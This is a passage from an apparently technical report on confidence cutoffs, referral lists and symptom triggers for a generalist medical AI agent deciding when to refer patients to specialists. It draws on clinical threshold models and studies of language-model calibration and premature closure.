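### The treatment thresholds of Pauker and Kassirer

Medicine has its own version of this argument. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, go through the derivation. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, the expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

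> Treat if p > 1 / (1 + B/H).

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that this is why doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Felder and Mayrhofer (2018), in *Threshold analysis*, extend the model to treatments that sometimes fail, much as e allows for specialists who are sometimes wrong.

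In this argument, p is the probability of one disease, while in the referral formula it is the chance that the generalist's diagnosis is right. The 1975 model also gives the doctor only two options, to treat or not. Pauker and Kassirer added testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which makes the model more like referral. The doctor withholds treatment when p is below a "testing threshold", treats without testing when p is above a "test-treatment threshold", and tests first when p is in between. Like a test, a referral uses resources and returns imperfect information, so it is worth making only if the result could change the patient's care.

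de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, report such thresholds for hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis. The figures come from doctors' choices in invented cases, combined with the accuracy of a rapid test. For a stable patient, the doctor should test when the probability of tuberculosis is between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable one, the range is 0.08% to 23%, and above 23% the doctor should treat without waiting.

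For a yes-or-no question, Chow's rule also gives a middle range of probabilities in which the system doesn't answer. With a rejection cost of 0.2, it answers "yes" above 0.8 and "no" below 0.2. The range is symmetrical because the rule weights both kinds of error equally. A system using it would rule out tuberculosis in an unstable patient with a 15% chance of the disease, whereas under the thresholds derived from the doctors' choices, the patient would be tested.

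This model may also undervalue referral because it uses a single error rate e for the specialist. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a test with graded results as a plain yes or no leads to too little testing. Specialist agents can likewise return graded opinions.

### What the formula assumes

The formula gives the lowest average cost only if four conditions hold. The confidence score must equal the true chance p, the developer must know the costs W and r, and the specialist's error rate e must be right for the case in question. The cases must also be independent, meaning that referring one patient doesn't raise the cost of referring another.

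Language models' confidence scores often don't match p. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had two small Qwen models answer each question in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, twenty times. When all twenty answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that treated full agreement as p = 1 would keep all these cases at any cutoff, although with a cutoff of 0.88 it should refer them. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, tested four models on general rather than medical questions. When the models used confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, they chose correctly in only 48–61% of cases.

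Errors in p also undermine the case for a single cutoff. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are only estimates, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better. The paper tested this on remote-sensing images, but the problem also appeared in Gemma-4-12B, which gave higher confidence whenever it reported an abnormality. Separate cutoffs for "abnormal" and "normal" would remove that bias, but they couldn't distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

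The harms and benefits are no easier to estimate. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most doctors said they would not treat for tuberculosis below a probability of 20–50%, while thresholds calculated from benefits and harms were 2–3%. In Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a threshold of 25% means that treatment helps a patient with the disease three times as much as it harms one without it, and a threshold of 2.5% means that it helps 39 times as much. One explanation for the gap is that doctors mind the harm they cause more than the harm they fail to prevent. In a Rwandan study of 28 health professionals, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. If estimates can differ this much for a well-studied disease, W could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is the difference between a cutoff of 0.7 and one of 0.88.

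Developers can also count the same harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that Pauker and Kassirer's formula requires the value of each outcome to be independent of the probability of disease. This fails when the outcome defines the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot. A similar mistake is possible with the referral formula, because W must measure the harm of an error once it has happened. Suppose one kept diagnosis in ten is wrong and each error does as much harm as 50 referrals, so the average harm per kept case equals that of five referrals. A developer who used that average as W would set the cutoff at 0.7 instead of 0.88, because the average already includes the chance of being wrong.

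The error rate e has to be the specialist's rate on cases that are hard for the generalist, since those are the ones it refers. Gourabathina and colleagues cite evidence that language models' errors are correlated, and the correlation is likely to be even stronger when the generalist and specialist are built on the same model. Suppose the specialist is wrong in 10% of all cases but in 40% of those where the generalist's confidence is around 0.6. Keeping such a case has an expected loss of 0.4W. If the referral itself adds a loss of 0.2W, referring the case has an expected loss of 0.6W. A developer who used the overall error rate of 10% would estimate only 0.3W for referral, so they would refer all of these patients and make the results worse.

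### Why one cutoff does not suit every disease

The cutoff falls as the specialist's error rate, e, rises. In the earlier rash example, the generalist diagnosed contact dermatitis with confidence 0.55. If a referral costs a fifth as much as a wrong diagnosis and the system has a dermatology agent with a 10% error rate, the cutoff is 0.7 and the case should go to that agent. If the only option is a rheumatology agent that gets half of all rashes wrong, the cutoff drops to 0.3 and the generalist should keep the case, because this referral would not improve its doubtful diagnosis.

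The cost of a referral can also vary, for example with the length of the patient's record. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which each case has its own rejection cost and therefore its own cutoff.

Variation in W causes a deeper problem, because the harm from an error depends on the disease the patient really has. Suppose that for the woman whose sudden headache the generalist called migraine with confidence 0.88, the other 12% consists of a 10% chance of tension headache and a 2% chance of a bleed around the brain. Let a referral count as a loss of 1, confusing the two ordinary headaches as a loss of 1, and missing a bleed as a loss of 500. Keeping her case then has an expected loss of 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 500, or 10.1. If the specialist misses one bleed in ten, referring her has an expected loss of at most 2.1 (1 for the referral, 1 for missed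 bleeds, and up to 0.1 for confusing the ordinary headaches), so she should clearly see a specialist.

Now suppose the whole 12% is tension headache. The expected loss from keeping the case is only 0.12, much less than the loss from a referral. Both patients have the same diagnosis and the same confidence, but only one should be referred, so no confidence cutoff can be right for both, even one set specifically for migraine. Franc and colleagues' version of the rule distinguishes between the two patients because it adds up the expected loss over every disease the patient might have. To use it, the system needs a probability for each dangerous alternative, and that probability could also serve as a separate referral trigger.

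### Learning to defer

Working out p, e and the costs by hand for every kind of case would take a lot of work, so in learning to defer, developers train a program to compare the generalist with the specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that when every error costs 1, the best possible rule for two models is to refer a case if the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of the referral. This is the formula from the start of the section with W set to 1.

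A plain confidence cutoff works as well as the best referral rule if ranking cases by the generalist's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the specialist. The two orders always match when the specialist is equally likely to be right on every case (constant e), but real specialists are good at some cases and bad at others.

In their experiment, they trained a small generalist on every category of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a larger model on all the dog pictures plus a varying share of the rest. When the larger model was trained on all the pictures, a cutoff on the generalist's confidence did about as well as a rule that compared both models' confidence. When it was trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog pictures, the cutoff sent it many non-dog photographs, and the comparison rule did much better.

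Asking the specialist for its confidence in every case would defeat the purpose of referring selectively, so Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict which model would do better. In one version, they ran both models on pictures with known answers and labelled each picture 1 if only the specialist was right, −1 if only the generalist was right, and 0 otherwise. The network learned to predict this label from the generalist's probabilities alone, and the system referred a picture if the prediction was above the penalty set for a referral. With a true dog specialist, this beat the confidence cutoff, most clearly when the system could refer only a small share of pictures. The network also learned not to refer pictures that neither model could identify, which a confidence cutoff refers for no benefit. In medicine, these would be patients whose records contain too little information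 for anyone to diagnose them.

Training the network can also fail. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other pictures, its mistakes were harder to predict, and the network did well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. If the specialist's errors are unpredictable, the trained rule is no better than an ordinary cutoff. All of these models were image classifiers with a fixed set of answers, so developers of a medical system would have to show that a language model's free-text diagnoses give the network enough to learn from.

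With several specialists, the program also has to choose among them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) treat the generalist as one of the available experts and give each expert a cost for each case. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common choice of cost, which is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise, plus a charge for using that expert. The program should pick the expert with the lowest expected cost, keeping the case if that expert is the generalist.

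Training can't minimise this cost directly, because the cost jumps whenever the program switches from one expert to another. Mao and colleagues replace it with a smooth substitute and prove that, under certain conditions, bringing the substitute close to its minimum does the same for the real cost. This guarantee applies to the average cost over cases like those in the training data. A program could meet it and still handle a rare disease badly, since rare diseases add little to the average.

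Rarely needed specialists have a similar problem. Cortes and colleagues explain that training tends to overlook them in favour of an expert that is the best choice for most cases. A medical system trained mostly on chest pain and coughs, for example, might almost never use its rheumatology agent. Cortes and colleagues adjust the training to give more weight to rarely chosen experts. They did not test this on patients, but on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, their method sent questions to much smaller models where these were good enough, while the earlier method overused expensive general models.

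### When specialists are busy

So far, each referral has had a fixed penalty r, which assumes that specialists are always available. If they can take only a fixed share of cases, say 20%, a system can refer the cases with the largest expected gain until it reaches the limit. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to choosing the right r. A queue is harder to handle because the penalty for a referral depends on how many patients are already waiting and how many will arrive later.

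In their October 2026 paper, Saketos and colleagues work out the best cutoff for such a queue. Cases arrive one at a time, and the system either accepts the language model's answer or adds the case to a queue for human experts. A wrong accepted answer has a cost, as do each referral and each round that a case spends waiting. The best policy refers a case if the model's chance of being right is below:

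> 1 − M/W

Here M is the marginal cost of a referral, including the expert's time and the extra waiting it causes for this case and later ones. This is the earlier formula with M in place of r and with e = 0, because Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right.

In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a referral and 0.03 per case for each round of waiting. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round, and the queue held up to eight cases. With these figures, the cutoff for the last case of a run is 0.69 when no cases are waiting, 0.35 when four are and 0.09 when seven are. If the confidence in that case's diagnosis were 0.5, the system would therefore refer it when the queue was empty but not when four cases were waiting. Earlier in the run, the cutoff can be lower because a referral may also delay later cases. When the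 queue is full, the system refers nobody.

This matters most when the specialists are people, because a hospital with enough computing power can run more copies of a specialist agent. But a hospital with a few machines of its own, like those the Dresden agent can run on, could still build up a queue at busy times.

Saketos and colleagues also drop the assumption that the model's accuracy at each level of confidence is known. The system has to estimate it from the experts' answers, which it gets only for the cases it refers. If the first few reviews happen to make the model look reliable, the system may stop referring similar cases and never correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so it refers more cases at first and fewer as evidence builds up. They prove that its total extra loss, compared with a policy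 that uses the true accuracies from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

On MedMCQA, learning from reviews made a large difference. A policy that treated the share of agreeing answers as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best version of the algorithm that learned from reviews. Agreement was such a poor guide that the ideal policy sometimes referred cases with more agreement and kept cases with less.

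The model applies one fixed penalty to each wrong answer and another to each round of waiting, whatever the disease. It therefore doesn't prioritize a suspected bleed over a rash, and it rejects both when the queue is full. A hospital would need to set W and the waiting penalty by urgency, and keep some capacity free for emergencies.

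## The list of diagnoses that always trigger referral

The referral list contains diagnoses that need a specialist even when the generalist is sure of them, like rheumatoid arthritis in the earlier patient. In Tiered Agentic Oversight, where medical agents pass risky cases up through several levels, requests for human review often came when confidence and assessed risk were both high.

The list is also easy to audit. A hospital can search its records for cases with a listed diagnosis that the generalist kept instead of referring, and if the software works there will be none. But the search would also find none if the system were failing to diagnose patients who have listed diseases.

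### What the list cannot catch

The rule compares the list with the diagnosis that the generalist names, because nobody yet knows which disease the patient really has. For a patient whose true disease is on the list L, the rule fails exactly when the named diagnosis x and its confidence c satisfy:

> x ∉ L and c ≥ τ

A patient with a listed disease misses referral when the generalist confidently names an unlisted disease instead. A wrong diagnosis still triggers referral if it is also on the list. For example, if the generalist mistakes a bleed around the brain for meningitis, and both are listed, the patient still goes to a specialist.

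In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with such a bleed, the generalist diagnoses the bleed in 80, meningitis in 5 and an ordinary headache in 15. Both the bleed and meningitis are on the list, so the first 85 patients go to a specialist. If the generalist's confidence is below the cutoff for 6 of the other 15, the rule refers those too and misses 9. Adding other dangerous diseases to the list would not help these 9, because the generalist diagnosed them with an ordinary headache. Adding migraine and tension headache would help, but then nearly everyone with a headache would see a specialist.

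The cutoff and the list both depend on the generalist's output, so the same misreading can defeat both. Two checks that each miss 10% of patients who need referral would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but could miss the full 10% if they fail on the same patients. Suppose the generalist overlooks that a headache reached full force within seconds, and so diagnoses migraine with confidence above the cutoff. Migraine isn't on the list, so neither check triggers a referral.

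The rule checks only the most likely diagnosis, so it can miss a dangerous one that is less likely. Suppose the generalist now gives the woman with the sudden headache a 0.88 probability of migraine, 0.06 of subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), and 0.06 of other ordinary headaches. Subarachnoid haemorrhage is on the list, but the generalist keeps the case because migraine is unlisted and its probability is above 0.7. It does so even though its own figures give her about a one in seventeen chance of a life-threatening bleed. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that safe triage differs from picking the most likely diagnosis because one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms, so the safe answer may be an improbable disease.

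Developers could repair the rule in three ways, each of which adds a new reason to refer and leaves the old ones in place.

| Rule | Refer the case if | Headache patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | Confidence is below 0.7, or the named diagnosis is on the list | Kept |
| **Check every diagnosis considered** | Any diagnosis under consideration is on the list | Referred, because the bleed is one of them |
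| **Set a limit for each disease** | The probability of a listed disease reaches that disease's limit | Referred if the limit for a bleed is 0.06 or lower |
| **Trigger on symptoms** | The patient has a listed symptom or finding | Referred, because the headache peaked within seconds |

All three would refer this patient, but they differ in how many other people they refer and how much they still depend on the generalist's judgement.

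### Checking every diagnosis under consideration

A differential diagnosis is the set of diagnoses a doctor is considering. Checking the whole set against the list takes almost no extra computation, since many systems already produce several candidates before choosing one.

A good differential nearly always includes something dangerous. *ClinDEF* (2025), a framework for testing the clinical reasoning of language models, awards up to ten points for the differential and gives none to a model that fails to consider subarachnoid haemorrhage for a headache. A generalist that did well on this test would mention it for every headache, so the repaired rule would refer every headache patient. If one headache patient in 100 had a listed disease, the other 99 would be referred as well. The same would happen with chest pain, because a careful differential includes a heart attack.

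A developer could reduce referrals by asking for a shorter differential, say three diagnoses instead of ten, but the number of referrals would then depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the patients. The check also treats a bleed with a probability of 0.06 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001, although only the first is a strong reason to order a scan.

### A probability limit for each disease

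The second repair uses those probabilities by giving each listed disease d its own limit, ε_d. The system refers the patient if the probability of d reaches ε_d. In the earlier headache example, missing a bleed was as bad as 500 referrals and the specialist caught nine bleeds in ten, so the limit for a bleed would be 1/450, or about 0.002. The headache patient's probability of a bleed is 0.06, far above that limit.

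*Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline for England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), last updated in April 2026, applies a limit of this kind to human doctors. It uses the positive predictive value of each symptom or combination of symptoms, meaning the share of patients with it who turn out to have the cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a value below 5%. According to NICE, the guideline group wanted to find more cancers and chose 3% for urgent referral after weighing the expense and the clinical drawbacks. The group used a lower, unspecified threshold for children and young people, and did not apply the 3% threshold to tests that family doctors can easily order.

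At a 3% limit, the patients who only just qualify for referral include about 32 without cancer for each one who has it. Most referred patients are somewhat above the limit, so the overall ratio is better. Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025) reports that around 6% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer lead to a cancer diagnosis, or about 16 patients without cancer for each one with it. A medical system that serves millions of people therefore accepts that about 94% of these referrals will be false alarms in order to catch a dangerous disease early. By that standard, a cutoff of 0.7 on the leading diagnosis is very weak protection, because it can leave up to 30% of the probability on other diagnoses.

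Lowering the limit can add a few referrals or a great many, depending on where patients' risks fall. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds*, searched the records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 and over for signs of eleven cancers. Moving the threshold from 3% to 2% would have made 8% more patients eligible for urgent investigation, and moving it to 1% would have made 136% more eligible. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, the number eligible rose from 211 at 3% to 249 at 2% and 5,044 at 1%. Lowering a limit by one percentage point could therefore overwhelm a specialty, so the limits need testing on local patients first.

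The 3% figure also can't be copied directly into a generalist agent, because it describes the average risk of everyone with a given symptom, including people at much higher and much lower risk. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, give the example of CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. Women at or above the usual cutoff of 35 units have an average risk of 9%, but a woman with a result of exactly 35 has a risk of 1%. A 3% threshold makes fewer people eligible when doctors apply it to individual risk than when they apply it to average risk. An agent that applied the guideline's number to its estimate of each patient's own risk would therefore be stricter than the guideline.

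Nicholson and colleagues also question using one threshold for most cancers. They argue for a lower limit where the next test is cheap and does little harm, such as a chest X-ray, and a higher one where it is expensive or risky, such as an endoscopy. This supports setting separate limits in a referral list. They add that the earlier move from 5% to 3% has had little robust evaluation, so the English experience is better evidence for how to run a risk threshold than for which number to choose.

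Low thresholds for many diseases can together cause a lot of referrals. If a list has 40 diseases and each threshold wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients, the system refers 33% of healthy patients, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). In practice the figure would be lower, because the same patients would exceed several thresholds at once, but it would still rise with the length of the list.

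The limits also require accurate estimates of small probabilities, which language models are poor at producing. Stated confidence tends to come in multiples of five, which is too coarse for a limit of 0.2% or even 3%. Estimating the probability by repeated sampling takes many runs, since a diagnosis that appears in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50. If the generalist has misread the history, it may give the bleed almost no probability, and the limits then fail along with the original rule.

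A developer should have the model estimate the probability of disease and leave the comparison with the limit to ordinary code, because a model told how bad a missed disease would be may not adjust its decisions correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all older than today's best, classify 768 patients as being at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompt stated how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm, from 20 times as bad to a twentieth as bad, in three different wordings. The models should have answered "high" more readily as misses became worse relative to false alarms, but only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed the tests for this. The information about risk was there, since the models' internal activations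 separated the patients who had diabetes from the others about as well as conventional statistical methods did.

### Triggers that come before the diagnosis

The third repair checks the patient's symptoms and findings before anyone names a disease. NICE's guideline can also work this way. Under it, a doctor should urgently refer anyone aged 40 or over with jaundice to check for pancreatic cancer, even if another explanation seems more likely. The guideline lists its recommendations both by type of cancer and by symptom. NICE's *Helping GPs make an early diagnosis of cancer* describes this arrangement as part of the update that lowered the threshold.

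Doctors have a rule like this for sudden headaches. The Ottawa SAH Rule (SAH stands for subarachnoid haemorrhage) covers alert adults with a new, severe headache that peaked within an hour and did not follow an injury. Rawson, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT*, list its six triggers, any one of which calls for further investigation:

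- age 40 or over
- neck pain or stiffness
- a witnessed loss of consciousness
- onset during exertion
- a headache that peaks instantly, known as a thunderclap headache
- limited bending of the neck on examination

The woman with the headache meets the fifth criterion, so under the rule she is sent for investigation even if the generalist were 99% sure of migraine. An agent can check the first five criteria by asking questions, but somebody has to examine her neck to check the last.

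Walton, Hodgson and colleagues (2022), in *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department*, combined eight studies of the rule, with 8,114 patients. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with a bleed that it flagged, was 99.5%. Its specificity, the share of patients without a bleed that it did not flag, was 23.7%. About 5% of the patients had a bleed, so in 1,000 similar patients the rule would flag nearly all of the 50 with a bleed and about 725 of the 950 without one. Some of those 725 would have another condition that needs a specialist, but most would be referred unnecessarily. The sensitivity is also uncertain, because its confidence interval extends down to 90.8%, and at that value the rule would miss about five of the 50 patients with a bleed.

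These patients had already come to an emergency department with a severe headache, and even there the rule covers only a minority of headaches. Suzuki, Itokazu and Tokuda (2021), in *External validation for sensitivity of the Ottawa subarachnoid hemorrhage rule*, reviewed 280 patients with a bleed at a Japanese hospital. Only 56 met the conditions for using the rule, which flagged all of them. A generalist agent would need other triggers for the remaining 80%, including simple ones such as reduced consciousness. There is less evidence for those triggers. *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache* notes that the sensitivity and especially the specificity of headache warning signs remain unclear because prospective studies are lacking.

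A list of warning signs, or "red flags", can perform badly, as one did for back pain. *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (2009) followed 1,172 patients who saw a primary care clinician in Sydney for new low back pain. The clinicians asked 25 red-flag questions, and 80.4% of the patients had at least one red flag. Only 11 patients, or 0.9%, had a serious disease, most often a fracture. Referring everyone with a red flag would have required about 942 referrals to find at most 11 people. Using their own judgement at the first visit, the clinicians raised only six false alarms but identified only five of the 11 serious cases.

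Red flags can also miss the patients they are meant to find. *Red Flags for Low Back Pain Are Not Always Really Red* (2018) found that, among 9,940 people with back pain at a specialist spine centre, 64% of those with spinal cancer had no associated red flag. That figure evidently doesn't count age as a red flag, since *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* gives a sensitivity of 72% for being over 50 in the same study. But age over 50 would have flagged two-thirds of the patients without spinal cancer. A history of cancer flagged only 4% of those without it, but detected only 32% of those with it. Each symptom trigger therefore needs its own evidence, and the Ottawa rule's high sensitivity doesn't show that a trigger for back pain would be sensitive.

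A language model can follow symptom rules quite faithfully. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around 314 guidelines that nurses use to advise callers by telephone. The model reads a note of the call, chooses the guideline for the main complaint and answers each of its questions with yes or no. One question is whether the vomit contains blood, other than a few red streaks on a single occasion. Ordinary code then checks the answers from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first "yes" determines the advice. On 566 invented cases, the system gave the correct advice 95% of the time, compared with 47% when the same model chose the advice directly. Advice that was too urgent fell from 44% of cases to 2%.

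That 2% is much lower than the false-alarm rates for headache and back pain because Janiszewski and colleagues scored the advice against the guideline's own answer, in cases written to test particular guideline questions. A system that follows the guideline gets full marks even if the guideline sends 16 healthy people to hospital for each sick one. The result shows that a model can apply a symptom rule, but not how many people the rule refers unnecessarily.

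The system also treats any symptom that the note doesn't mention as absent, which is risky with real notes. *Headache in the Neurological Emergency Department* reviewed the records of 1,020 headache patients at a German hospital. None of the doctors' notes covered all nine red flags the researchers looked for, and the notes did not record whether the patient had a thunderclap headache. If the woman's note left this out, the system would answer "no" and the trigger would not work. A generalist agent should therefore ask every headache patient how quickly the headache came on, and ask again if the answer is missing.

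This repair still depends on the generalist if the same model extracts the symptoms from the conversation. The model can misread "it hit me all at once", though extracting symptoms is a simpler task than diagnosis. Having patients report their symptoms on a form removes that step. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a system for patients who have left hospital, with fixed triggers for chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis and suicidal thoughts. These triggers operate separately from the language model's interpretation and send the patient straight to a human clinician, however confident the model is. Of the three repairs, only this one can provide a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the generalist's diagnosis being right.

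### Who writes the list, and where listed cases go

Experts disagree about which diseases, limits and symptoms belong on the list. A 2016 review, summarised in *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care*, found 46 different red flags in 16 guidelines on back pain. A committee agreed on the 3% threshold for cancer, and NICE calls the approach consensus-based and pragmatic in its replies to comments on the guideline. A developer must also make such judgements, but can publish the list with a reason for each entry so that hospitals can challenge it.

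Rare diseases are the most likely to be left off the list. Zuo and colleagues, who built KG4Diagnosis around common diseases, acknowledge that its effectiveness for rare diseases and unusual combinations of symptoms needs more investigation. Adding a rare disease to the list helps little if the generalist never names it, and checking the whole differential or setting a probability limit still requires the disease to come up as a possibility. A trigger based on symptoms can refer a patient even if nobody has thought of the disease. NICE's guideline has a section on symptoms, such as unexplained weight loss, that many cancers can cause. It also advises doctors to consider a review for people whose symptoms are linked to a higher risk of cancer but who don't qualify for referral. A generalist agent could similarly contact patients again after a few days and reopen the case if they haven't improved.

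The list can also include diseases that no specialist agent covers. In KG4Diagnosis, a patient with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, would have no suitable specialist agent, like the earlier patient with the rash. Sending the case to the rheumatology agent would count as a referral in the system's records but might not help the patient. Each entry on the list therefore needs a named destination, which should be a human doctor when no suitable agent exists.

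The system should refer some listed diseases to a human even when a suitable agent exists. KG4Diagnosis has a neurology agent, but it can't scan the woman's head. Walton and colleagues found that a CT scan within six hours of the headache starting detects 98.7% of bleeds, if a radiologist who regularly reads such scans interprets it. In the two studies of later scans, the figure was 90% or less. The system should send her to hospital at once, and the neurology agent can review the case while she travels.

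## How patients who need a specialist are missed

A confidence threshold can miss patients who need a specialist even when the generalist's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the generalist diagnoses migraine in 100 patients, each with a confidence of 0.88. About 12 of these diagnoses will be wrong, but with a cutoff of 0.7, none of the patients are referred, including any of the misdiagnosed ones who need a specialist.

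An overconfident non-referral is a case the generalist kept only because its stated confidence was higher than its real chance of being right. The table compares three invented groups of 100 patients, all diagnosed with a stated confidence of 0.88. The assumption is that a quarter of the misdiagnosed patients needed a specialist and none of the correctly diagnosed patients did.

| Real chance of being right | Wrong diagnoses | Missed escalations | Overconfident non-referrals |
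|---|---|---|---|
| **0.88** | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| **0.80** | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| **0.60** | 40 | 10 | 100 |

At a real chance of 0.80, the agent's overconfidence changed no decisions because an accurate score would still have been above the cutoff. At 0.60, it kept all 100 patients from being referred, although 90 of them needed no specialist. Recalibration would refer everyone in the 0.60 group, which would prevent 10 missed escalations but not the other eight.

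*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates a model's confidence in a diagnosis from its decision to answer, ask for clarification or escalate. A model can have low confidence in its diagnosis and still answer. A cutoff, τ, guards against this because ordinary code refers any case with confidence below it. But the generalist still decides when it has asked enough questions, and that decision leads to many of the misses.

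### A decisive question never asked

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,387 exam-style cases, once with the full patient record and once with only a brief note and up to 20 turns to question a simulated patient. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower when the models had to ask for information, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 31.6%. The models' questions were nearly always relevant, but they uncovered only 10–37% of the record. Depending on the model, 45–100% of the interviews ended early. The researchers concluded that models struggle to identify and act on the findings that separate one diagnosis from another.

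More recent models also miss information about the patient. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, GPT-5.5 covered 85% of the items about the patient's main complaint but only 56% of those about mental state. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) found that the most common omission was past medical history, which DeepSeek-V3 failed to ask about with a probability of 0.952.

Models are especially likely to answer without enough information when a case looks harmless. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on health questions that lacked important context. The models committed to an answer too early in 5–36% of cases when the question contained signs of urgency, and in 73–96% when it contained none. This is a problem for a generalist agent because the missing fact may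 be what would have made the case look urgent. For example, a sudden, severe headache can look like an ordinary migraine if the agent doesn't ask how fast it came on.

A confidence cutoff would still protect her if confidence fell when information was missing. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, using GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers first added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Even the strongest warning hardly changed average confidence, which fell from 0.809 to 0.798 for GPT-5 and from 0.909 to 0.895 for GPT-4o. But the researchers had not removed any facts, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the models were arguably right to stay about as confident.

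They then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose that option in only 15.6–38.2% of cases and otherwise picked a wrong answer. The table leaves out LLaMA-3, which had the lowest rate, because its published figures show more confident wrong answers than wrong answers in total.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong answer | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
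|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| **GPT-5** | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 gave the most wrong answers of these four models, but it was much less confident in them, with an average confidence of 0.691. A cutoff just above 0.8 would refer about three-quarters of its wrong answers, compared with three in ten of GPT-4o's and almost none of Mistral's. GPT-5 could therefore be the safest of the four under a referral rule, even though it was the worst at abstaining. However, the test only roughly approximates an incomplete history, because the patient's details were all present and only the right answer was missing.

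The remedy for this is to require certain questions for each complaint. For instance, ordinary code would stop the generalist from keeping a headache case until the record included how quickly the pain reached its peak. The evidence for this is indirect. Asking more questions doesn't seem to help much, since accuracy in Mohamed and colleagues' study levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest accuracy in conversation, 42%, after uncovering 14% of the record, while HuatuoGPT uncovered 37% of the record and had an accuracy of 36%. The required questions should therefore be the few whose answers could change the decision.

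The system also has to check that the patient has answered the question. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) examined ten runs of an interview conducted by a language model. One run contained no question about safety. In six others, the patient disclosed something worrying and the model changed the subject without acknowledging it. When asked about self-harm, one patient answered "not really" and spoke of being tired of everything, and the model's next question was about concentration. A clinician given the same case spent six consecutive turns following up on a similar reply. A vague answer to a required question should lead to a follow-up question or a referral.

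Telling the model to be careful is easier but less effective. When Handler and colleagues added an instruction to ask, abstain or escalate when appropriate, the rate of premature answers across 861 health questions fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points, from a starting range of 21–45%.

### Evidence that points both ways

A generalist can have all the facts and still discount those that don't fit its diagnosis. In one interview from *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, the patient mentions taking on extra work and messaging people with ideas unprompted. These are possible signs of hypomania, a state of raised energy that occurs in bipolar disorder. The model, Qwen3 235B, kept asking about depression and wrongly diagnosed major depression. It still got full marks for gathering evidence because it had collected enough support for its own diagnosis. A safety check that tested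 only whether the diagnosis had support would also have passed this case.

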